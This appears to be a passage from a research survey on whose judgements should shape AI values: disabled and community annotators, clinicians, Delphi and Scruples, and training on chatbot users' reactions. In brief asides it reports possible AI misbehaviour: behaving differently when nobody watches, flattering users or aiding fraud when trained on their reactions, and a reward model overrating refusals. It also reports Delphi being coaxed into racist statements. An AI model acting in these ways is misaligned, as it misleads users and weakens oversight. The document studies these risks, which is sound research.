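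A person's position might affect what they know. A wheelchair user has to know which entrances have a step, while people who walk up that step every day have no reason to notice it. Language may work the same way, since someone who has heard the same remark from strangers for years knows what it usually implies.

Calling first-hand experience expertise is a stronger claim than saying that people with different lives have different preferences. For example, in response to the comment "You can't have light-sensitive migraines if you're blind," a disabled person explained to researchers that many legally blind people still have some sight. Anyone can check that fact and learn from it. If she also said she liked the phrase "disabled person" better than "person with a disability", she would be stating a preference. A chatbot may have good reason to respect it, but people who use the other phrase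 haven't overlooked a fact. One test of expertise is therefore whether a person can tell others something those others can check or come to see for themselves.

In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue that machine learning practitioners often mistake this kind of expertise for bias. If developers treat the average label as the truth, an annotator whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased. But she may disagree because she knows more than the others, in which case the average may reflect prejudice. Fleisig and colleagues also point out that a model's decisions affect some people more than others. Fairness is therefore a separate reason to listen to those most affected, even if they have no special knowledge.

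### Disabled people and comments about disability

Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, compared the judgements of 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people. They collected 200 comments, 175 of them ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people. Each participant read definitions of toxicity and ableism, then rated up to ten comments for both on a ten-point scale. These were the average ratings:

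| Comments | Quality rated | Disabled raters | Non-disabled raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ableist | Toxicity | 7.07 | 6.01 |
| Ableist | Ableism | 7.15 | 6.19 |
| Not ableist | Toxicity | 2.55 | 2.44 |
| Not ableist | Ableism | 2.23 | 2.25 |

The two groups' ratings differed by about a point, but only on the ableist comments, so the disabled raters weren't just stricter in general. However, the researchers had found the ableist comments largely by searching for posts in which disabled people complained about them, which made a gap likely.

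The participants' written explanations are better evidence of expertise than the average ratings. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the comment about blindness and migraines only as showing a misunderstanding of disability, while the disabled participant identified the false belief behind it. Disabled raters gave the comment "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" 9.67 for toxicity, compared with 3.80 from GPT-4. First-hand knowledge could also make people more lenient. One comment pointed out that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Claude rated it 6.6 for ableism, but disabled raters recognised it as a complaint about prejudice and gave it 1.33. Another commenter prayed for God to take away somebody's wheelchair. Google's Gemini described this as extremely malicious, but a disabled participant thought that people who say such things may not realise that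 some injuries and illnesses are permanent.

Disabled participants also disagreed with each other. One was outraged by a question about how wheelchair users urinate, while another said questions aren't offensive if the person asking really wants to understand. Both positions are reasonable, and learning more about disability wouldn't necessarily bring them closer.

### Who can interpret a reclaimed slur?

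Some communities have reclaimed slurs against them and use them among themselves to express pride or affection. Whether a post containing such a slur is hateful then depends on who wrote it and why. Members of the community should be well placed to judge this. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, recruited 21 annotators through networks for Black people, queer people and women in AI. Six to nine annotators judged each set of 100 posts, which contained a slur against their own community. They said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech, first supposing that its author belonged to the community, then that the author didn't.

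The annotators agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was between 0.17 and 0.20 for authors from the community. For outside authors, it ranged from −0.06 for the n-word to 0.25 for the b-word. The n-word score may be misleading, because this measure also falls towards zero when nearly everyone gives the same answer, and most annotators probably wanted to report outsiders who used the n-word.

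Some of the disagreement came from missing context. For instance, an annotator and a researcher discussed a post about wanting "a lemonade moment", which one of them took as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought was nonsense. People in the same community could also relate to a word differently. A trans interviewee didn't reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging mainly to gay men who aren't trans.

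Even so, the annotators understood things that software missed. Chance and colleagues compared the share of annotators who would report each post with its score from PerspectiveAPI, a commercial toxicity detector. For posts with the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 if not, so the detector in effect scored Black authors' posts as if outsiders had written them. It also gave a high score to a post about smoking that used British slang for cigarettes. For the b-word, though, the detector's scores were slightly closer to the annotators' judgements when the author was from the community.

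Chance and colleagues didn't ask outsiders to rate the posts, so their study doesn't measure how much better insiders were than other people. But it counts against the common practice in hate speech research of recruiting people from the targeted group and treating their labels as the right answer.

### Patients and clinicians

Mental health support has recognised professionals, and AI developers rely on such experts to rate the safety of chatbot replies, but the experts rarely agree on what is safe, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026). Stanford University (2026) adds that averaging their ratings doesn't produce a reliable evaluation. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) links each clinician's judgements to a "framework" that reflects their personal and cultural experience as well as their training.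 Lived experience therefore affects the ratings even when only professionals give them.

*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports on an early trial of a chatbot safety test, in which 15 clinicians rated simulated conversations. Pairs of clinicians gave the same rating 48% of the time when judging how well the chatbot had detected risk, and 36% of the time when judging whether it had responded appropriately. With four possible ratings, two people picking at random would match about 25% of the time.

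There is less evidence about how people who have been ill judge the same chatbots. *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025) tested a chatbot that takes users through a standard depression questionnaire. Participants who had received mental health treatment before found its recommendations slightly less helpful than the others did, but the two groups rated it similarly on the three other questions. The researchers made more than 30 comparisons between participant characteristics and ratings, so this one difference could easily be due to chance.

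In two other studies, professionals rated chatbots higher than patients did. In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, 185 people seeking psychotherapy at a German clinic rated chatbots they had used for their mental health. Their average ratings were 57 out of 100 for usefulness and 50 for trustworthiness, and they were divided on whether the chatbots had understood their emotions. In *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT as a digital advisor*, 20 doctors and psychologists played patients in a crisis and gave ChatGPT more than 8 out of 10 for helpfulness. This difference doesn't establish that professionals overrate chatbots, because the patients were judging their own past use of various chatbots, while the professionals were acting out short scenarios. A fair comparison would need patients and clinicians to rate the same replies, which did not happen in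 any of these studies.

People with lived experience and clinicians can also answer different questions. In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, people who had experienced self-harm, partner violence or substance misuse reviewed replies from GPT-4 and Claude to scenarios based on their own accounts. The researchers wanted to know whether the replies captured what these people had been through, and a clinician can't decide that for them. Clinicians may also underestimate the danger a person is in. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), 71.6% of clinicians' ratings matched the exact level of suicide risk assigned to the simulated user. About nine in ten of the incorrect ratings were too low, although the simulated users may have expressed the risk badly.

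However, a reply can make someone feel understood and still be unsafe. A person with a paranoid delusion might feel understood by a chatbot that agrees with the delusion. The professionals who played patients gave ChatGPT's replies lower marks for appropriateness in the psychosis scenario, and clinical training should count for a lot here.

### Getting at the experience behind a rating

A rating records a person's verdict but not the experience that led to it. In *Towards Experience-Centered AI*, Gautam, Chandra and colleagues (2025) propose the LEAF framework for bringing that experience into the design and testing of AI systems. They describe lived experience as retrospective, emotional and contextual, and a developer could learn something different from each aspect.

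Retrospective accounts record how people later interpret an event, which can differ from how they reacted at the time. For example, a user may find a chatbot comforting late at night and decide a month later that it kept her from calling a friend. A rating she gave that night would not have reflected this later view. An account of her emotions might explain that a harmless-looking reply distressed her because of an earlier trauma. She can also describe the context, including her culture, her relationships and what she was trying to do when she opened the chatbot.

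The LEAF framework covers people's sense of self, health, social and cultural identity, and learning. It also treats the knowledge health practitioners gain from years of work as lived experience, so a patient and a psychiatrist both speak from experience, but of different things. Gautam and colleagues used existing research and case studies to propose what to collect, but they didn't test whether the resulting models are better.

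*Label from Somewhere*, by Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), tries out a method called reflexive annotating, in which annotators say, as they label, which parts of their background influenced each judgement. The method draws on Harding's idea of "strong objectivity", which holds that researchers become more objective by opening their own position to scrutiny than by hiding it. Thirty crowd workers took part, and five of them later gave hour-long interviews.

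The workers first wrote down what they understood by social identity, then described their ethnicity, gender and ability and how each had helped or harmed them at work, in education or in relationships. Next, they rated the fairness of a job advert for a secretary and an advert for a beauty product. Finally, they highlighted the passages in both adverts that had seemed fair or unfair to them. They gave each passage a label such as "class" or "religion", or a label of their own, and briefly explained the connection.

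Some workers drew on their own experience and others on imagination. One Black woman said the task was easy because she had faced such discrimination since childhood. A man said he had never lost a job to a preference for women but could easily picture how upset he would be. In an ordinary dataset, their ratings would look like the same kind of evidence. The relevant part of a person's background also changed with the text. One participant referred to her gender when reading the job advert and to her ethnicity when reading the beauty advert, a change that a fixed demographic profile would not have shown.

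Several participants recognised what they didn't know. One wrote that she had no first-hand understanding of disability and tended to overlook disabled people's needs. Another had called the job advert very fair, then reread it and noticed that asking for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual people.

The study had no comparison group that just read the texts twice, so the second reading may have been enough to change her mind. Thinking about ethnicity, gender and ability beforehand probably also made people more likely to mention them. Arzberger and colleagues chose texts with obvious cues about fairness and didn't train a model on the results. The method is also slow. Participants spent 32 minutes on average, which at £9 an hour comes to about £2.40 per text. The researchers suggest using it selectively, for high-stakes or morally complicated questions.

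### Communities and volunteers

STELA, which Bergman, Marchal and colleagues published in 2024, collects norms from communities instead of ratings from individuals. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes it as a series of deliberative focus groups with underrepresented communities in the United States. A group might say that a chatbot shouldn't assume disabled people want a cure. Developers could add this norm to the written principles they use for AI feedback, where it would affect far more answers than the group could rate. But a norm agreed by a group can hide differences within it, like those between annotators who labelled reclaimed slurs.

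In all these methods, researchers choose both the people and the questions. In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) asks how ordinary people's experiences with AI could reach those who make decisions about it. She proposes turning public feedback into evaluations of AI systems, because evaluations can influence important decisions. This is difficult because each way of gathering feedback reaches a different group of people.

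Dai has analysed posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which show what users bring up without prompting. But such data covers only people who use the product, and researchers can rarely tell from usage records why people used it or what happened afterwards. They can ask about these things in a formal study, though the setting is less natural. Academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 American states, and it is unclear how this affects who takes part. Opinion polls reach a wider public, but Dai trusts them only for rough impressions. She mentions one set of results in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative.

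Her last option is to let anyone file a report. People then decide what is worth reporting, so they can describe harms that no researcher thought to ask about. But the number of reports is a poor guide to how common a harm is, since some people complain more readily than others. People who don't realise that an AI system has affected them won't report anything.

### Objections to relying on experience

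One person can't speak for a whole group, and people sometimes generalise too far from their own lives. One participant in the study by Arzberger and colleagues said that her psychological problems helped her understand how people with mental disabilities must see the world. Her experience may make her more sympathetic, but she can't learn much from it about schizophrenia, for example, if she has never had it. Still, a person doesn't have to be typical to find a real problem. If a blind user says that her screen reader can't read a chatbot's table properly, developers can test this themselves. They need a larger sample only when they want to know how many people have the problem or object to an answer.

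Labelling people by identity can also essentialise them, by treating a category as if it determined what its members think. "Disabled" covers blind people, people with ADHD and people with chronic pain, and more than half of the disabled participants in the study by Phutane and colleagues reported more than one disability. Developers can avoid much of this problem by asking about the relevant experience, such as whether someone has used a screen reader or called a crisis line. Letting people name what influenced each judgement also helps somewhat, though one worker criticised the beauty advert mainly because poorer people couldn't afford the product, then labelled the passage "gender". Arzberger and colleagues had tried letting participants define their identities freely, but found that this risked overwhelming them.

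Recounting harm can also be painful. One man in that study became emotional when he recalled his childhood, and a few participants wrote almost nothing. The researchers think these participants chose to limit their emotional or mental effort because the task felt too personal, because they doubted that identity should matter, or because crowd work rewards speed. Fleisig and colleagues warn that collecting more data from minorities may burden them unfairly, especially if the finished system serves them no better. Detailed personal accounts also make it easier to identify people. Phutane and colleagues reduced the strain by wording questions in the third person, letting people skip them, and paying up to $10 for a survey designed to take 15 minutes. A developer should also check whether people have already described the same harm publicly before asking anyone to relive it.

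The most serious problem is that experience can mislead people about causes. A woman whose depression lifts while she is using a chatbot can't tell from her own case whether the chatbot helped, because she might have recovered without it. Clinicians can make similar mistakes, since they rarely see people who get better on their own. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that lived experience lacks scientific rigour, and reply that it should complement other data by exposing blind spots. Their reply is convincing when the aim is to discover harms, but to find out what caused those harms, researchers need comparisons, such as giving the chatbot to a randomly chosen half of a group.

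### When experience should prevail

First-hand experience should outweigh majority opinion on what a remark implies to the people it is about, and on whether they can follow a piece of advice. If most outsiders read "autism makes you smart" as a compliment, but autistic people repeatedly explain why it demeans them, the outsiders' greater number is not a good reason to side with them. Experience should also outweigh professional opinion on what a situation felt like and whether a reply described it accurately.

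Professionals should normally have the final say on diagnosis, medication and immediate danger when they have good evidence and broadly agree. But patients' reports should be enough to prompt an investigation. Suppose several former patients say that they stop mentioning suicidal thoughts once a chatbot gives them a hotline number, while clinicians consider the number essential. The patients know why they went quiet, but neither group knows how often this happens or whether another wording would work better. A trial could answer both questions. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* offers a way to include both kinds of knowledge from the start. In its healthcare project, Samiksha, community members and subject experts work together on the categories for judging a chatbot's answers.

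Experience can't settle a dispute between people who share it. If Black annotators understand a post the same way and still disagree about whether a platform should allow it, recruiting more of them will show how common each view is, but someone will still have to choose a rule. Whether or not they know more than everyone else, the people a slur targets have a strong claim to take part in that choice because they bear most of the consequences.

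## Can models learn values from records of social life?

People judge each other's conduct all the time without a developer asking them to. They tell stories in which the thief gets caught, ask strangers online who was in the wrong, and frown at someone who jumps a queue. Developers could train models on these judgements to teach them how people think they should treat one another, which ratings of chatbot answers rarely cover. The first systems to try this came before ChatGPT and are now mostly of historical interest, but language models still learn from text full of such judgements.

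### Stories as examples of good behaviour

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists at Georgia Tech, suggested in *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* that a machine that understands stories could learn the values of the culture that produced them. Georgia Tech's press release of the same title (2016) gives the example of a robot sent to pick up a prescription. If the robot's only goal is speed, its best plan may be to take the medicine and leave without paying. Riedl and Harrison's system, Quixote, rewards the robot for behaving like the protagonist of a story, who waits in line and pays.

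Quixote learns from a set of example stories about the same activity, which people can supply without knowing how to program. It combines them into a plot graph, a map of the events that normally happen and their order. The agent earns rewards for actions that fit the graph, and uses reinforcement learning to find a way to reach its goal while collecting them. In an emergency, the agent can still depart from the usual order. In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl tested the system under ideal conditions in Pharmacy World, a simple simulated grid.

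Riedl and Harrison described their work as preliminary. Their method also depends on someone choosing suitable stories, since the protagonists of some stories, such as heist films, steal. A plot graph suits errands that nearly everyone does in the same way, but it offers little help with a family quarrel, where people disagree about what the decent thing to do was.

### Verdicts from an online forum

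On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collected 32,766 of these anecdotes and 626,714 verdicts from the comments. Commenters could blame the poster, the other person, everybody or nobody, or ask for more information. The median anecdote had eight verdicts. In one anecdote, the poster had shut the door on a salesman before he could speak, and all seven commenters who gave a verdict blamed the salesman.

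The researchers trained language models to predict what share of commenters would give each verdict. They scored the predictions by cross-entropy, which is lower when the predicted shares are closer to the real ones. Predicting equal shares for all five verdicts scores 1.61, and the best model scored 1.03. The researchers estimated that even a perfect predictor would score 0.74, because nobody can foresee exactly how a handful of commenters will vote.

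Most of the best model's advantage over predicting equal shares could have come from learning how the forum usually votes. Commenters blamed the other person in 54% of verdicts and the anecdote's author in 30%. A program that predicted the forum's overall percentages every time, without reading the anecdotes, would score roughly 1.13.

Models did much better with short descriptions. Lourie and colleagues also made about 10,000 pairs of actions and asked crowd workers which action in each pair was less ethical. For one pair, all five workers thought telling a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in a library was worse than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The best model scored 0.78 on this task, close to the human score of 0.80. The researchers concluded that models had more trouble following a complicated story than making basic ethical judgements.

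### What happens to a split verdict

Suppose a man posts that he told his sister she couldn't bring her toddler to his wedding, and 20 people reply. Nine blame him, eight blame his sister, two blame nobody and one wants more information.

*Scruples* labels each anecdote with its most common verdict, so the label here would be "author", even though 11 of the 20 people didn't blame him. If two of the nine who blamed him had never seen the post, the most common verdict would have been that his sister was to blame. A model trained only on labels would treat this anecdote like one where all 20 people blamed the author.

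The dataset also keeps the number of votes for each verdict, so developers can train a model to predict the split of 45%, 40%, 10% and 5%. Lourie and colleagues found that training on the full split usually gave slightly better predictions than training on the winning verdict alone. A prediction of 50% for a verdict may reflect a divided community, or it may reflect uncertainty about what a united community thinks. To distinguish the two, they had the model predict a range of possible splits, which is narrow in the first case and wide in the second.

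Even the full split leaves out the commenters' reasons, so someone who blames the man for banning children counts the same as someone who blames him for announcing it a week before the wedding. The researchers counted only direct replies to the post, so if the man explained further down that he had offered to pay for a babysitter, and three people changed their minds, the dataset would miss that exchange. The dataset also lacks the sister's side of the story. The verdicts aren't fully independent, because commenters can read earlier replies before writing their own.

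The researchers also shortened each title to an action, such as "not letting my sister bring her toddler to my wedding". This phrase leaves out the babysitter, the short notice and anything else that might have changed a commenter's mind.

### Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) built Delphi from a language model with 11 billion parameters, as described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*. Delphi learned mainly from short descriptions of situations, and it responds to a new description with a judgement such as "it's rude". It labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

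Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contained 1.7 million judgements. About 1.5 million came from Social Chemistry, a dataset of everyday rules of thumb written by crowd workers. The total is larger than the number of separate judgements people made, because the researchers multiplied the examples by turning statements into questions, changing verb tenses and reversing rules. They changed "it is kind" to "it is rude", for example, so that Delphi could learn to disagree.

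The researchers reported that Delphi answered 92.8% of new examples correctly, where an answer counted as correct if at least two of three crowd workers found it plausible. When asked to classify situations as good, bad or up to the individual, Delphi chose the expected category 80% of the time.

Delphi did better than general language models of the time. OpenAI's GPT-3 sorted situations into two categories correctly about 60% of the time without examples and about 76% after seeing 30. Since a few examples helped GPT-3 this much, some of Delphi's lead probably came from learning how the Norm Bank words and classifies its judgements, rather than from knowing more about morality.

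The public soon found Delphi's weaknesses. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but called $15 billion wasteful. Visitors also got it to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements, and its developers added a disclaimer to the website within days.

### The critics and the reply

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, argued that the whole approach was mistaken. Some of their criticisms concern the data. Delphi called it bad to drink soy milk if one is allergic to soy, but doing so is unwise rather than immoral. The question "should I do my homework?" can be about a person's wishes, their goals or the rules, and a short text may not show which.

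Talat and colleagues' main argument is that Delphi, a model trained on crowd workers' moral judgements, treats the average opinion as the right one. The average of many people's guesses at an ox's weight can be very accurate, and anyone can check it by weighing the ox, but no measurement can check an average moral judgement. If most people in a region are prejudiced against Roma, a model trained on their judgements can learn the prejudice. Talat and colleagues argue that societies overcome such views through debate, so people need a right to contest moral judgements. Delphi's users couldn't question the crowd workers behind an answer, and those workers had no control over how the model reused their judgements, so it was hard to assign responsibility for a bad answer.

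The Delphi team has replied that it set out to describe people's judgements without prescribing a moral truth. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi as predicting the judgements of people in the United States, mostly educated, white crowd workers. The team defends including cases like the soy milk one by citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent boundary between moral norms and social conventions. It also argues that learning from many people's examples leaves researchers less room to impose their own values than writing rules would.

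The reply holds for Delphi as a research instrument. "Most of these crowd workers would call this rude" is a description, and someone could check it by asking them. But Delphi's answer was "it's rude", with no indication of whose judgment it was. The team also used Delphi to pick the most morally positive sentences for stories, and other researchers used it to steer agents in text-based games away from harmful actions. In those uses, its predictions about people's judgments became a standard for what a machine should do, which is what Talat and colleagues had objected to.

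The two sides are closer on prejudice than they first appear. Jiang and colleagues tested whether Delphi would agree that 213 groups of people have each of 38 basic human rights. It failed in 1.3% of cases overall, but in about 6% of cases where the group was defined by wealth or social class, such as poor or homeless people. Asking whether people *should* have each right reduced the overall failure rate to 0.2%, which suggests that Delphi sometimes treated the original wording as a claim about how the world is.

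The team now supports a mixture of examples and principles, an idea it takes from the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed looking for patterns in many people's moral judgements, and he later added that principles of justice must sometimes overrule popular beliefs. The researchers tried two versions. For Delphi+, they collected new judgements on questions that the public demo had got wrong, which cut the failure rate on rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. Their hybrid system breaks a question into parts, for example when asked whether genocide is acceptable for the greater good. It combines Delphi's judgement of each part with rules such as "do not kill", then looks for the answer with the fewest contradictions. Someone still has to choose the rules, so this brings back some of the discretion that learning from examples was meant to reduce.

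### Delphi's successors

General chatbots now do much of what Delphi was built to do, since people can ask them whether their own behavior was bad. GPT-4, given no examples, scored 79.5% in the 2025 comparison, below Delphi on Delphi's own kind of data. Developers shape these chatbots' moral answers with preference comparisons and written principles, but the models have already been trained on an enormous amount of gossip, fiction and argument. The contrasting value biases of the Llama and Gemma reward models suggest that such text affects a model's values even when no developer has selected it for that purpose.

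Another approach trains models on social responses instead of finished verdicts. In 2023, Ruibo Liu and colleagues designed a simulation in which many language models act as members of a society. One drafts an answer to a question, others comment on it, and the first revises its draft. The researchers then train a model on the drafts, comments and revisions. The model can learn how to respond to criticism, which a forum label doesn't show. But the feedback comes from AI, so if all the models misunderstand a norm, none of them will correct the mistake.

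Real people could give feedback without words. A machine with a camera or microphone might treat a smile or a warm tone as approval and a frown as disapproval, and adjust its behaviour to reduce disapproval. This could help with norms that people follow without being able to state them, such as how close to stand to a stranger. But it can be hard to tell what caused a frown. The person may dislike what the machine did, have a headache or be prejudiced against the customer the machine is serving. The same expression can also mean different things in different cultures. A machine trained only to avoid frowns might learn to misbehave when nobody is looking.

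### Can such records be trusted?

People don't always do what they say. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants chose differently when they read a moral dilemma than when they acted it out in virtual reality. This gap is a serious problem for predicting behaviour, but less so for learning norms. People who lie to their friends may sincerely believe that lying is wrong, and their words then express the norm better than their actions do. Text is weaker evidence of what people will accept when a norm is hard to follow, because most commenters have never had to do what they recommend, such as telling a sister to leave her child at home.

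Representativeness is a harder problem, because both the people and the situations in the data are unusual. Several of the datasets behind Delphi draw heavily on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", and Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general population. People also choose which quarrels to post and tell only their own side, which may help explain why commenters usually blame the other person. Jiang and colleagues cite research showing that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups. But Delphi still classified eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there consider it unclean, and adding more American anecdotes wouldn't correct that error. Lourie and colleagues avoid part of the problem by claiming only to predict one community's verdicts, and they warn that its norms may not suit another.

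The third worry is that a model trained on approval will treat whatever most people believe as true. *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback*, an online essay by a self-described non-expert, gives the example of someone who believes eating meat is wrong although 90% of people disagree. A chatbot should be able to help that person think through the consequences of their view without constantly steering them back to the majority's. The essay proposes rewarding models for pointing out that a claim is controversial and for presenting opposing views fairly, whichever side is more popular.

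How serious this worry is depends on the training target. A model can learn to predict that people split 45 to 40 without taking either side, but rewarding it for the most widely approved answer pushes it towards the view of the 45%. The danger is clearest where a judgement rests on facts. Delphi said that pregnant women shouldn't drink coffee, and three of its developers marked the answer as approximately correct. Talat and colleagues point out that the main American association of obstetricians recommends moderate consumption. Popular opinion can't settle that question, so a model should rely on medical evidence.

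### Reading about social life and taking part in it

A person who reads about the wedding quarrel learns what strangers thought of it, while the man who banned the toddler learns from what happens afterwards. His sister may stay away, his mother may phone to complain, and he may apologise or persuade them that he was right. What he does next changes the situation, and he has to live with the result. The people he affected can also tell him that he has misunderstood what upset them.

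A model trained on the forum's verdicts gets none of this. The verdict is fixed before training starts, and a wrong prediction lowers the model's accuracy but hurts nobody. The model can't ask the sister what happened, and she can't object to how it uses her story. Delphi's public demo came a little closer to taking part. Visitors' questions exposed its mistakes, and the team used them to train Delphi+, though the researchers decided which mistakes to fix.

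Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* argues that this difference matters a great deal because human intelligence is closely tied to goals, values and a particular social environment. It concludes that developers probably couldn't insert goals into a generally intelligent machine, which would have to develop them through its own social and cultural upbringing. This argument rests on human psychology, and machines may not need to learn the same way. For example, Quixote's pharmacy robot could learn to queue from stories alone, at least in a simple simulation.

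People also learn many norms second-hand. Most children know that murder is wrong without having seen a murder, and they learn from gossip what can lose someone their friends. Reading also lets learners make mistakes without hurting anyone. Participation is most useful where the right action depends on how a particular person responds, as when someone apologises or teases a friend. Developers can collect that kind of evidence from deployed chatbots, since users respond to what the chatbots say, but mistakes can then harm real people.

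## Can models learn values from their users' reactions?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *DRIFT* that only 1–3% of chatbot users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and warn that these users often hold extreme opinions. Many more people show what they think of an answer by what they do next. They correct a mistake, rephrase the request, ask for more detail, say thanks or leave. Developers can infer approval or disapproval from these actions without asking for a rating, and this is called implicit feedback.

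Suppose the user panicking about a presentation gets the blunt reply and writes back, "This isn't helping. I need to know what to do tonight." Her message shows what the reply lacked, while a thumbs-down would show only that it failed. If she writes nothing, her silence could mean that she was reassured or that she gave up on the chatbot.

Most of the research uses WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their conversations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the users' messages. Excluding opening requests, about 36% repeated a request with some feedback, and fewer than 2% expressed approval. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used another model and other categories, and found criticism in 17% of follow-ups and praise in 1%. The amount of criticism depends on how researchers define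 it, but praise was rare in both studies.

Continued use is an especially ambiguous signal. Jin and colleagues found that in 83% of messages after the fifth turn, users renewed an earlier request and added feedback. A long conversation can mean that the chatbot keeps failing, so a company that rewarded its model for long conversations could be rewarding failure.

### Turning a complaint into a comparison

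Jin and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). A language model first summarises each user's past conversations as a "persona", a short description of what that person likes. When the user complains about a reply, the model rewrites it using the complaint. The researchers then use direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the model to favour the rewrite over the original, with the persona included in the prompt.

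Most requests get no complaint, so RLHI has a second version for them. The model writes 64 replies to a request, and an existing reward model scores each one, taking the user's persona into account. The highest-scoring reply is used as the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response.

The researchers trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on 100 WildChat users whose last five conversations they had held back. OpenAI's o3 read each user's earlier conversations and judged whether that person would prefer Llama's reply to ChatGPT's original. It favored Llama's replies 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% after training on the rewrites. But it also favored a version trained on rewrites made without seeing the complaint 46.3% of the time, so about 70% of the gain didn't depend on what users had said. Ten people also compared replies and preferred each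 RLHI model to the untrained Llama about 73% of the time, although they were judging other people's conversations.

Unfiltered complaints were of little use. Training on the rewrites raised scores by 17.7 to 23.4 points with quality filtering, but by only 2.5 to 3.3 points without it. The filter relied on a reward model trained on ordinary preference comparisons, so older judgements determined which users' reactions counted. The researchers had also replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama to avoid training on another company's outputs, so each complaint was attached to a reply the user had never seen. A request for more statistics, for example, might be paired with a Llama reply that already contained them.

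### A reward model built from reactions

Peng and colleagues trained a reward model, WildReward, on users' reactions. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to sort users' follow-ups into five levels: rejection, correction, unclear, engagement and satisfaction. A relevant follow-up question counted as engagement, and the model labeled a follow-up "unclear" whenever the evidence was weak.

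The researchers then looked for approval they had missed. If an unclear message closely resembled an approving one within two turns, they relabelled it as positive, which added about 12,310 examples. They checked 20 such cases, and 90% supported the assumption.

The researchers handled refusals separately, because users often complain when a chatbot rightly declines a dangerous request. The sorting model reviewed the complaints and corrected 572 that it classified as unjustified. After dropping the messages that were still unclear, the researchers had about 186,000 examples, scored from 1 for rejection to 4 for satisfaction.

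WildReward predicts the probabilities that a user's reaction to a reply will be above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The reply's score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 2.7. Unlike Bradley–Terry rewards, these scores have a fixed range, from 1 to 4, so developers can compare them across different requests.

The larger WildReward model, with 8 billion parameters, picked the correct answer 69.7% of the time on a test where style and length can mislead a judge. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. WildReward did worse on the general test RewardBench, scoring 86.0% against a best score of 95.1%, and was slightly worse than the best models at predicting human preferences. When Peng and colleagues used WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. Training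 with a conventional reward model raised it to 60.4.

The 572 corrected refusals made up only 0.3% of the data. Without them, the smaller WildReward model scored a proper refusal above a harmful answer 28.5% of the time, and with them 90.4%. But its accuracy on harmless requests, where it should score the helpful answer higher, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. The correction kept users' complaints from training the model to underrate refusals, but made it overrate them instead. Both outcomes depended on which complaints were judged fair, and gpt-oss-120b made that judgement.

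### Learning from the next message in hindsight

The method of Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, needs neither comparisons nor a reward model. In one of their examples, a user wants a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model says yes and adds that water is wet, and the user objects that they asked for one word only. The researchers show the model this objection together with the original request, then recalculate how likely it would have been to write each word of its reply. For each word or word fragment, the training signal is

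log(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

If the probability of an unwanted word falls from 0.20 to 0.05, the signal is −1.39 and training makes the word less likely. If a word's probability doubles, the signal is +0.69 and training makes it more likely. When the user changes the subject, the probabilities stay nearly the same and the model learns almost nothing, so developers don't have to sort feedback from other messages first.

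Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions. It gained about half as much when trained on randomly chosen conversations. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. When the researchers instead trained Qwen3-4B to copy ChatGPT's replies in the logs, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so the improvements didn't come from imitating ChatGPT.

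The method also adapts quickly to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model's replies beat the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. When the researchers reversed the user's tastes, the model soon adapted. They show that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises whatever the person in the conversation finds rewarding. This is harmless if the person likes short answers, but the same method would also train a model to flatter someone who likes flattery or to help someone who wants to commit fraud. The researchers warn that it can't distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones.

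### Why the gains don't always appear

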